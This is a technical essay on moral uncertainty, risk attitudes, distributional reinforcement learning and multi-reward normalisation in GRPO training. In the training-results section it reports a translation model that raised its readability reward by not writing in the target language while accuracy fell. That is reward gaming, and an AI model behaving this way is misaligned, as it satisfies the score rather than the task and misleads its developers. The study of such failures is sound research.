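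A risk-neutral agent will still choose a compromise that is nearly as good as the best option under every theory, so neutrality is less reckless than it may sound. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, with one dose of a drug and two dying patients. The whole dose would give Anne, a human, 50 units of welfare, or Charlotte, a chimpanzee, 100. Splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 either way. Giving everything to Charlotte is worth 100 if her welfare counts and 0 if it doesn't, while splitting the dose is worth 98 or 49. The expected values are 50, 50 and 73.5, so Susan should split the dose.

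### Long series of choices

Zhao gives a more direct argument for neutrality, but it concerns uncertainty about outcomes. Suppose one response to a disease has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if 100 officials faced the same choice and the results were independent, there would be only a 2.8% chance that all of them choosing the risky response would fail to save more people in total than all of them choosing the certain one.

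Over n such choices, the total's average grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. A long enough series of gambles therefore appeals to any agent that isn't extraordinarily risk-averse. Zhao counts an agent as extraordinarily risk-averse if its utility function falls exponentially or faster as losses grow. The choices needn't be identical, as long as no single one has stakes that dominate the rest. Zhao then argues that an agent should make each choice according to the plan it prefers for the whole series. Otherwise it can choose the safe option every time and end up with a series it likes less. He concedes that someone near the end of life may have too few choices left for this argument to apply.

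The argument needs independent risks, so Zhao says it doesn't extend to moral uncertainty. If a theory is false today, it will be false tomorrow too. In the three-option example, an agent that takes A a hundred times scores 1,000 if the first candidate is correct and 0 if the second is, whereas taking C a hundred times scores 400 for certain. The expected square root of the total is 18.97 for A and 20 for C, so the cautious agent still prefers C. If A instead had a separate 60% chance of scoring 10 each time, its total would be close to 600 and its expected square root about 24.5.

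This suggests that an agent might reasonably treat the two kinds of risk differently. Bad luck with outcomes tends to average out over a lifetime, but a mistake about the objective doesn't. An agent could be neutral about outcomes and cautious about which candidate is correct, which is the pattern of the reverse version when the candidates are cautious. Mistakes about the objective may partly average out if the agent faces many moral questions with unrelated answers, but a moral theory usually answers many questions at once.

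### Spread and acceptable risk

The philosopher Chelsea Rosenthal, quoted by Zhao, argues that it is sometimes too reckless to risk a moral catastrophe. An act that may be excellent or horrific can have the same expected value as one that may be mildly good or mildly bad, but the difference in stakes seems to matter.

We can make this precise by treating an option's choiceworthiness under each theory as a random variable whose spread reflects uncertainty about the option's outcome. Suppose that, under each of two equally credible theories, one option has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, while another has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that anything below 0 is impermissible. If choiceworthiness is normally distributed, the first option has about a 27% chance of being impermissible, and the second has almost none. Maximising expected choiceworthiness still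 means choosing the first option, because the expectation doesn't depend on spread.

Similar theories also tend to give low scores to the same outcomes. If we average the two theories' scores for each outcome, the average has a standard deviation of 10 when the scores are perfectly correlated but only 7.1 when they are independent. In the independent case, the chance that the average falls below 0 is about 20%. A rule based only on expected value doesn't account for this difference either.

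However, this average seems to be the wrong thing to measure. If only one theory is correct, the score under that theory is what matters, and its standard deviation is 10 whatever the correlation. Averaging can even hide all uncertainty about the objective. Option 1 in Dietrich and Jabarian's example is worth 4 or 0, depending on which theory is correct, but its average across the theories is 2, with no spread. An agent that wants to be cautious about which theory is correct has to consider how far apart the theories' scores are before averaging them.

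In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) rejects expected choiceworthiness for government decisions that expose people to danger, but he does not recommend a more cautious formula, even though caution seems especially natural in such cases. In his example, a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic knows what each policy would do but is unsure how to judge the results.

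| | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected value | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | **10** |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | **31** | 0 |

Expected value and a square-root curve both favour a full lockdown. A logarithmic curve narrowly favours a partial lockdown, and maximin favours none. A government that is more cautious about moral theories therefore does less about the virus, because the libertarian theory gives both kinds of lockdown their lowest scores. Van de Poel criticises maximin for ignoring that this theory has a credence of only 0.2. He also doubts that anyone can compare levels across theories, as maximin requires.

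His main objection to expected choiceworthiness is that a government should be able to give moral reasons for the risks it imposes. A government that followed a single theory could say that a policy protects the vulnerable or respects people's rights, but one that maximised expected choiceworthiness could only point to the calculation. That calculation mixes the strength of each reason with the credence in the theory behind it, and it would still do so if a curve were applied to the scores.

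This objection seems overstated. The government could say that a full lockdown protects the most vulnerable, that it takes the libertarian complaint seriously, and that it thinks the complaint is less likely to be correct. Van de Poel accepts justifications that weigh reasons against each other, and it is not clear why a justification should become unacceptable when it also mentions how likely those reasons are to be sound.

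Van de Poel would prefer decision makers to deliberate, treating moral theories as sources of complementary reasons and considering moral uncertainty from the start. Uncertainty may be a reason to find out more or to choose a policy the government can reverse. Decision makers can also imagine how each option might turn out, judge the results by several theories, and try to avoid any result that is unacceptable under a credible theory. This is another form of caution, and it needs no numbers as long as some option avoids all such results. If none does and the decision can't wait, he suggests looking for the least unacceptable result, which brings back the problem of comparing theories.

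### The objection to moral hedging

In Dietrich and Jabarian's framework, neutrality, caution and deference all require comparing value across theories. Nissan-Rozen (2015) argues in *Against Moral Hedging* that such comparisons are meaningless. He presents a counterexample to maximising expected choiceworthiness and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty, and suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that theories are comparable.

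The avalanche example shows how hard it can be to compare theories that disagree only about risk. Suppose the rescuer gives equal credence to a neutral theory and a cautious one, and that the cautious theory's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of the number of people saved. Under the neutral theory, the gamble scores 5 and the sure rescue 4. Under the cautious theory, the gamble scores 1.58 and the sure rescue 2.

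If saving one person for certain is worth the same under both theories, these scores are already on a common scale. The gamble is then worth 3.29 on average and the sure rescue 3, so the rescuer should gamble. If instead saving all ten is worth the same under both theories, we must multiply the cautious theory's scores by 3.16, which gives 5 for the gamble and 6.32 for the sure rescue. The gamble is then worth 5 on average and the sure rescue 5.16, so the rescuer should save the four.

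If Nissan-Rozen is right, neither scale is correct, because there is no fact about whether one theory favours the gamble more strongly than the other favours the sure rescue. In that case, a rule that weighs these strengths against each other cannot be applied.

One possible reply is that the square roots are the wrong numbers to compare. Both theories treat every life as equally valuable, so each life saved could count as one unit under both, with the cautious theory's attitude to risk kept separate. Under the cautious theory, the gamble is then as good as saving 2.5 lives for certain, since the square root of 2.5 is 1.58. The sure rescue is worth 4 under both theories, while the gamble is worth 5 under the other theory and 2.5 under the cautious one, or 3.75 on average, so the rescuer should save the four. Separating caution from value makes the common scale easier to find here. Someone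 who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis can't give this reply, because on that view the cautious theory's utilities already measure value.

MacAskill and Ord reply to worries about comparing value across moral theories by pointing to easy cases. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give far more to the poor, but his argument leaves the rest of common-sense morality unchanged. It seems obvious that giving to Oxfam matters more on Singer's view than on the common-sense view. Similarly, a version of utilitarianism that ignores only Richard Nixon's wellbeing presumably gives everyone else's wellbeing the same value as ordinary utilitarianism does.

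They defend expected choiceworthiness only for theories that are comparable, and they accept that average and total utilitarianism may not be. A counterexample that relies on incomparable theories would not refute their rule. Nissan-Rozen needs the stronger claim that no theories are comparable, which is hard to believe about Singer or Nixon. His diagnosis is more plausible for theories with little in common, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism. An agent uncertain between those two may have to use a rule such as bargaining, which doesn't need a common unit.

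## What can distributional reinforcement learning keep apart?

An agent can be cautious about its objective and neutral about luck, or the reverse, only if it can tell how much of its uncertainty comes from each. Most reinforcement learning agents can't, because they learn only the average return of each action (the return is the total discounted reward from that point on). Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole return distribution, so it can at least distinguish a safe action from a risky one with the same average.

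### Learning a distribution

The usual method relies on the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value equal to the average of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ Q(S′, A′) ]

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same equation to distributions. The random return Z replaces its average Q:

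Z(s, a) =_D R + γ Z(S′, A′)

The symbol =_D means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose an action earns 2 and leads to a state where the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If γ is 0.9, the action's return is 2 or 11. An ordinary agent stores only the average, 6.5, and can't distinguish this action from one that returns 6.5 for certain.

Earlier researchers had trained agents to learn return distributions for special purposes such as avoiding risk. Bellemare and colleagues argued that the distribution matters even for an agent that only maximizes its average return, and their algorithm set new records on Atari games. They also found that learning can become unstable while the agent is still improving its policy. Two actions can have the same average return but different distributions, so the learned distribution may change abruptly when the agent switches between them.

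To make such an agent cautious, a designer can replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution into a single number. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to some fraction q of the probability. Brown and colleagues use a form that also works when there are only a few possible outcomes:

CVaR_q(Z) = max_σ ( σ − E[max(σ − Z, 0)] / q )

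The agent picks a target σ, divides its expected shortfall below σ by q, and subtracts the result from σ. The best target is the boundary of the worst fraction q of outcomes, called the value at risk. Value at risk is also a popular measure, but it ignores how bad the outcomes below that boundary are.

For the action that returns 2 or 11, CVaR is 2 when q = 0.5 (the worst half of outcomes) and 6.5 when q = 1. For a single decision, a designer can therefore adjust the agent's caution by changing q, without changing what the agent has learned about returns.

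### What pooling loses

A return distribution doesn't show where the uncertainty came from. Suppose an agent has two equally likely candidate objectives. In the first case, an action returns 0 or 10 on a coin flip under both objectives. In the second, it returns 10 for certain under one and 0 for certain under the other. If the agent pools the candidates into one distribution, the result is an even chance of 0 or 10 in both cases.

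An agent that keeps a separate distribution for each candidate can treat the cases differently. A nested rule first reduces each candidate's distribution to a number, then combines the numbers across candidates. The table uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes wherever a rule is cautious.

| Rule | Both candidates say 0 or 10 | One says 10, the other 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then take the worst half | 0 | 0 |
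| Average within candidates, worst half across them | 5 | 0 |
| Worst half within candidates, average across them | 0 | 5 |
| Worst half within candidates and across them | 0 | 0 |

Dietrich and Jabarian's two options have the same structure. The general way to split the uncertainty is the law of total variance:

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | i)] + Var(E[Z | i])

The first term is the variance within each candidate i, averaged over the candidates, and the second is the variance of the candidates' means. The total variance is 25 in both cases, but it comes entirely from the first term when the candidates agree and entirely from the second when they disagree.

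*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* proves that the third rule in the table, averaging CVaR across models, never makes an action look riskier when beliefs about the models become more spread out around the same average. A bank that could set its capital requirement this way would have a reason to adopt more spread-out beliefs, which would worry a regulator.

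As a remedy, it proposes letting the credences vary within a range, pooling the models at each set of credences, and taking the worst result. Suppose the agent sets its caution about chance by using the average of the worst 80% of outcomes, and its caution about disagreement by letting each credence vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The action is then worth 3.75 when the candidates agree, just as it would be if the agent were sure of its objective, and 2.5 when they disagree.

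When the models are candidate objectives, CVaR across them depends on their zero points, much as maxmin does. Given the three options, an agent that maximizes CVaR over the worst half picks C. If we add 90 to the second candidate's scores, the agent switches to A, because none of those scores are then in the worst half.

Applying CVaR within each candidate and then averaging avoids this. Adding 90 to the second candidate's scores raises the value of every option by 36, so the agent's choices stay the same. Multiplying those scores by 100 changes how much weight the candidate gets, but not how cautious the agent is about chance. A designer can therefore set caution about chance and the scale factors independently, provided the agent is risk-neutral about which candidate is correct.

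### Methods that treat the two layers separately

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to be cautious about what they don't know, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to chance in the environment. They had self-driving cars in mind, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Their agent has a set of possible models of its environment and credences in them. It can apply a curve U to the return of each run, or to the average return under each model. The second version maximises

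Σ_m p_m U( E_m[R] )

where p_m is the credence in model m and R is now the total return. This is the formula for V(a), with models in place of candidate objectives. They use an exponential curve, U(x) = e^(βx)/β, which is cautious when β is negative.

The first version is cautious about both chance and uncertainty over models, although they describe it as sensitive only to chance. With β = −0.2, applying a curve to each run's return makes the action in the table as good as a sure 2.83 whether the models agree or disagree, because averaging over runs and then over models is the same as pooling all the runs. The second version separates the two kinds of uncertainty, valuing the action at 5 when the models agree and 2.83 when they disagree.

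Their planning algorithm keeps a separate value function for each model. In each state, it picks the action with the best curved average across models, then updates every model's values on the assumption that the agent will take that action. In a gridworld, the cautious agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one. In an option-pricing task, which used their second algorithm, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. This is odd because −0.001 is the closest of the three to neutral. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say that the second algorithm badly needs lower variance, so the differences may come more from noisy training than from β.

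They also concluded that cautious agents explore less. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses the same kind of curve in the opposite direction. Its agent prefers actions whose value it is unsure of, so it tries them, and O'Donoghue proved that it explores efficiently. If an agent could find out which candidate objective is correct, caution across the candidates may similarly make it less likely to do so.

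*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) combines this approach with distributional learning. It trains several distributional learners on different resamples of the data, so that differences between the learners reflect uncertainty due to limited data. It then applies one risk measure to each learner's distribution and another across the learners. Earlier methods used a weighted sum of the two corresponding variances. Doubling every return doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so the balance between average and risk in those methods depends on the unit of reward.

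On a simulated highway with ten cars, their agent crashed less often than several rivals, including a version of itself that averaged CVaR across learners. They also tested averaging CVaR against using CVaR in both layers on mixtures of 100 bell curves. Averaging underestimated the risk, while using CVaR in both layers came closer to the CVaR of the pooled data. But if pooled CVaR is the goal, the agent could pool the data and compute it directly. Using CVaR in both layers can also give a very different result from pooled CVaR. Suppose two candidates have equal weight, and one gives 10 for certain while the other gives 0 or 10 on a coin flip. At the worst-half level, pooled CVaR is 5, but using CVaR in both layers gives 0, because taking the worst half twice leaves only a quarter of the probability.

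*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses an exponential curve in both layers. Some of its objectives are the same as ordinary cautious planning with the average transition probabilities. This is probably because, when both layers use the same β, the outer exponential undoes the logarithm that turned the inner layer into a certainty equivalent, leaving the pooled calculation. To treat the layers differently, a designer has to give them different parameters.

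Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, tried to produce attitudes to risk and ambiguity through training alone. To make an agent risk-seeking, they drew several possible next states at each step and tended to give it the ones it valued most. Favouring the ones it valued least made it risk-averse. For ambiguity, they trained several agents on familiar tasks, then trained a top-level agent on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, showing it the values that the first agents assigned to each action. The first agents agreed on familiar tasks and disagreed on unfamiliar ones, so the top-level agent learned what to do when they disagreed.

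Boxes of coloured marbles can illustrate the difference between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion. A purely ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between a guaranteed payoff of 0 and a gamble with known odds that averages 0, but it avoids a box whose payoffs it doesn't know. A risk-averse agent with a prior over the unknown payoffs avoids both the gamble and the box.

In the experiments, the trained agents became sensitive to risk and ambiguity. The two attitudes come from separate changes to training, so a designer can make either change alone. But the top-level agent still maximises its average payoff. It becomes cautious if disagreement came before low payoffs in training, and bold if disagreement came before high ones. Its caution looks more like a learned belief that unfamiliar situations turn out badly than an attitude towards them.

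### Curves before and after averaging

In multi-objective learning, where an agent balances several rewards, a designer can apply a curve to the average return on each reward or to the returns of each run before averaging. The two methods rank the options differently in the three-option example if the agent may toss a fair coin between A and B. If the designer averages first, the toss has an expected score of 5 on each candidate. The square root of 5 is 2.24, so the toss beats C, which is worth 2. If the curve comes first, the toss is worth 1.90 when it picks A and 1.26 when it picks B. The average is 1.58, so C wins.

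An agent that averages first has trouble acting on the coin's result. Suppose it tosses the coin and the coin picks A. Taking A is now worth 1.90, taking C is worth 2 and tossing again is worth 2.24, so the agent wants to toss again, and the same is true if the coin picks B. To stop, it must count the score that the second candidate would have received if the coin had picked B. An agent that applies the curve first takes C without tossing the coin.

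Skalse and Abate prove that a single ordinary reward function can't express either kind of curve. They show that if one reward function ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too. The coin toss shows why a curve applied after averaging fails. Under any single reward function, the toss is worth the average of A and B, so it can't be better than both. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward function also can't express rules that maximise the lowest average return, give one reward absolute priority or count how many rewards reach a threshold.

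The paper compares this result to Harsanyi's theorem, but this one is harder to prove because there can be infinitely many histories and because it considers only the gambles that some policy can produce.

When the discount factor is at least 0.5, their theorem about rewritten rewards allows only straight lines as curves on a run's total return. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic curves that economists commonly use to model risk aversion.

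There are two ways around these theorems. The first is to require only that the best policy stay the same. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function, so a designer who already knows that C is the right choice can just reward C. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly.

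The second is to use a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. Each state then identifies the full history, including the return so far, so the reward can depend on that history. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one. Adding the return so far to the state, as Kim and colleagues do, is a more practical version of the same idea.

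Together, the theorems mean that a designer who combines several candidate reward functions into one ordinary reward function can choose only their weights, each a credence multiplied by a scale factor. The designer has to put any curve into the learning algorithm or the state.

### Sticking to a plan

Even with a suitable algorithm, an agent that uses CVaR may abandon its plan. Suppose a game starts with a coin toss for 10 or nothing, and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a second toss for 10 or nothing. The agent judges its total winnings by CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

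Before the first toss, the best plan is to toss again if the agent gets nothing. The worst half of outcomes is then 0 and 10, which average 5, whereas taking the sure 4 would make the worst half 4. But after getting nothing on the first toss, the agent prefers the sure 4, because the worst half of another toss is 0. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes static risk, which applies the risk measure once to the total, from dynamic risk, which applies it at every step. For CVaR at this level, dynamic risk means assuming that the worst half of transitions happens each time. Dynamic risk is time-consistent but more pessimistic. It also nests one risk measure inside another, but over time steps instead of candidates. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025)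 uses such nesting to learn from people's preferences.

A distributional agent does not avoid the choice between them by applying CVaR to its learned distribution whenever it acts. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy optimises neither static nor dynamic risk. To see how this can happen, suppose the agent can instead play a second game, with two compulsory tosses for 9 or nothing.

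| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | **5** | 4.5 |
| Dynamic CVaR | **4** | 0 |
| CVaR of the learned distribution, applied at each step | 4 | **4.5** |

The agent in the last row knows that it would take the sure 4 in the first game, so it values that game at 4. It values the second game at 4.5 because it applies CVaR to the total of the two tosses. It therefore picks the second game, which both of the other agents reject.

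The usual remedy for static CVaR is to include in the state how much more reward the agent needs to reach the target σ in the formula above. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* does this by subtracting each reward from the remaining amount. In the first game, the best plan has a target of 10. If the first toss pays nothing, the agent still needs 10. A second toss would leave it 5 short on average, while the sure 4 would leave it 6 short, so the agent tosses again as planned.

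The agent also has to find the right target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines learning on the enlarged state with a search over a grid of starting targets, and proves that the result is approximately optimal. *Beyond CVaR* points out that static risk is easier to interpret but leaves the agent's later attitude to risk unclear. In the first game, the agent starts out cautious but acts as if it were risk-neutral after getting nothing.

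Caution across models causes similar problems. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that average the return within each model and apply a risk measure across models. It covers all risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of different returns and never fall when every return rises. If the true model stays fixed, the worst case and the best case are the only such measures that always let the agent plan by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. If a new model is drawn at every step, the average works too.

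Even with a fixed model, calculating the average value one step at a time can give the wrong answer, because the agent's experience is evidence about the model. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state, and its chance of staying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the state is worth 1.386 on average. The one-step calculation gives 1.347 because it ignores that an agent that has stayed once probably has a high chance of staying again.

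CVaR doesn't work with dynamic programming, which needs a measure that adds up over independent risks. If CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes, a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 0, but two such tosses together are worth 5. O'Donoghue notes that only linear and exponential utility functions give measures that add up in this way. But discounting also requires that halving every return halves its value, and exponential utility fails this requirement. With β = −0.2, a toss for 20 or nothing is worth 3.37, while a toss for 10 or nothing is worth 2.83.

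Benyamine and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are uncertain. An agent that is unsure only of its reward function has an easier problem, because it can maximise the average return by planning for the mean reward function. It can also apply CVaR across candidate reward functions without working step by step. Its expected return under each candidate depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so Brown and colleagues find the best policy for the whole problem with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

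Planning for the whole problem matters even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent chooses one of A, B and C, twice, and maximises its worst score across the two candidates. If it treats each choice separately, it takes C both times and scores (8, 8). If it plans ahead, it takes A once and B once and scores (10, 10), which is better whichever candidate is correct. To carry out this plan one step at a time, it has to keep a running total for each candidate.

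## What do systems trained on several reward signals do in practice?

Developers now often train a language model on several rewards at once. One reward may check whether an answer is correct, another whether it has the right format, and a third whether it is short enough. Developers usually want all of these, so they use weights instead of credences, but the rewards come in different units, as candidate objectives do. Most recent methods address how much influence each reward has, and few include a curve.

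### Adding first or standardising first

In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. If an answer's reward is r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Developers with several rewards have usually calculated the advantage by adding the rewards and standardising the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardise each reward before adding them. GDPO also standardises the sum across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the training library TRL has one setting for normalising rewards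 before adding them and another for their weights.

Suppose a group consists of options A, B and C, the rewards have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and someone multiplies the second reward by 100.

| Advantage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise | −1.13 | **1.30** | −0.17 |
| Standardise, then add | **0.32** | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Adding the rewards before standardising pushes the model towards B, because nearly all the variation in the total comes from the second reward. Standardising first removes the factor of 100 and favours A, as the straight-line rule did with the original scores.

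Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. If each reward is standardised first, both correlations are 0.71.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that adding the rewards before standardising them loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In another of their examples, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. They say GDPO would learn from this case,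 but with equal weights it wouldn't, because the standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, points out more generally that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, however different their scores on each reward. Standardising each reward first has the same limitation. It divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so different trade-offs count as equal.

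### Equal say on every prompt

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is variance normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended as a way to give theories equal influence. GDPO and MO-GRPO normalise separately for each prompt, which makes them narrow rules. The three philosophers preferred a broad rule.

The weakness of a narrow rule is clearest in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, standardising preserves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A reward standardised on its own therefore has the same influence whether that difference is large or small. In a test with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation moved the probabilities at which training settled by up to 0.19, and the effect did not shrink steadily as the group grew.

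*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of four answers. When all four have the right format, the format reward is constant and has no effect. The length scores may then range only from 0.61 to 0.76, but GDPO rescales them to the same spread as any other reward, so a trivial difference in length can have a large effect on that prompt.

Standardising also makes a reward's weight depend on how often the model earns it. If the model earns a pass-or-fail reward with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For a model that keeps to the length limit 98% of the time and answers correctly 50% of the time, the standard deviations are 0.14 for length and 0.5 for correctness. A point for length then counts about 3.6 times as much as a point for correctness. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts GDPO's weights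 according to how close the model is to mastering each reward.

In a large group, dividing by √(p(1 − p)) has the same effect on training as replacing the success rate p with 2 arcsin(√p). This curve flattens until p reaches 50% and then steepens, so it favours even progress among rewards the model usually misses and specialisation among those it usually earns. A designer who standardises rewards only to give them equal influence also introduces these preferences.

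Ichihara and colleagues also tried something closer to a broad rule, estimating the mean and variance of each reward once, on older data, and then keeping them fixed. This worked almost as well as standardising within each group, which suggests that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every prompt. They warn that fixed estimates can make learning unstable when new data has different statistics.

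Equal influence also depends on the rewards being uncorrelated. If two of three rewards measure the same thing and the third is independent, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each duplicate a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third reward 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations in the denominator, but when added to GDPO's last step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the rewards' relative influence doesn't change.

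*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* changes the balance, but its correction puts a negative weight on length or structure, which the designer wanted to reward. The method still scored higher than GDPO on the designer's weighted sum, mostly because more of its answers parsed and scored above zero (87.1% against 83.3%). It also uses one scale for the whole batch instead of one for each prompt, and that change alone might explain the gain.

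### What happened in training

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more, so they dominated under GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalizing them. A Llama model trained this way avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese at all, which raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO.

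When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after training with GRPO, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preferences for the two methods became similar. So fixing the rewards can remove much of the need for normalisation, at least when someone has noticed the flaw.

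A simpler test used 50 actions and three rewards. For each action, the three rewards had the same average value, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO was slow to learn the less noisy rewards or failed to learn them, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Standardising is clearly right here, since the first reward varies most only because it is noisier. But a reward can also vary a lot because more is at stake, and standardising reduces its weight in the same way.

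Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. When Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a general quality reward and a conflicting length reward, MO-GRPO moved the quality reward from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length reward from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the quality reward to 5.81 but lowered the length reward to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider little change the right outcome when both rewards matter. They admit that equal weights would be a problem if one reward were for safety and the other for style, and they suggest adding weights after standardising.

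Liu and colleagues did use such weights when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). On AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO reduced the share of answers that were too long from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. With GDPO, 0.2% were too long and accuracy was 53.1%.

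They reduced the weight on length to restore some accuracy. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They think this is because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, so the model optimizes the easy reward almost regardless of its weight. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better. GDPO's accuracy then rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers too long, and changes in the weight had more predictable effects.

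In the tool-calling test, a model had to use software tools in a fixed format. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO, 76.3% with GRPO, and 0% when the rewards were added without dividing by any standard deviation. Dividing a group's total rewards by one number doesn't change the balance between rewards within that group, so the division must matter because it changes how much each group counts relative to the others. It may give full-sized advantages to groups whose answers differ only in format, which would otherwise have little effect on training.

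Other work has since used GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

These experiments change the normalisation without adding a deliberate curve. A designer could add one by transforming each reward before standardising it. With a square root and the original weights, the advantages in the three-option group become 0.14 for A, −0.35 for B and 0.21 for C, so training favours C, the compromise. The curve has no effect in groups of two, because standardising a pair of rewards keeps only their order. If the group contains only A and C, A has an advantage of 0.2 with or without the square root.

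*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method called GOPO that would have this effect in groups of any size. GOPO replaces rewards with ranks, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons and only their rankings are trustworthy. Applying an increasing curve to rewards does not change their ranking, so a designer who ranked each reward separately could not make the model more cautious by applying such a curve first.

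### A curve with a reference answer

Paying for brevity only when an answer is correct is a strict form of "and". A concave curve can produce a gentler one, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, showed. Their reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and replace the reward r with

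u = log σ(r − r_ref)

This is the logarithm of the chance that someone would prefer the answer to the reference. Suppose an answer is good on a property if it beats the reference on that property. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so if the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on every property.

For example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum. After the transform, training favours the first answer, because it has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second has a chance of about 45%.

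The curve is nearly linear well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on raw rewards can make that answer ten times as likely, compared with only 1.01 times for transformed rewards. The transformation also reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model where its scores are already high and probably less reliable.

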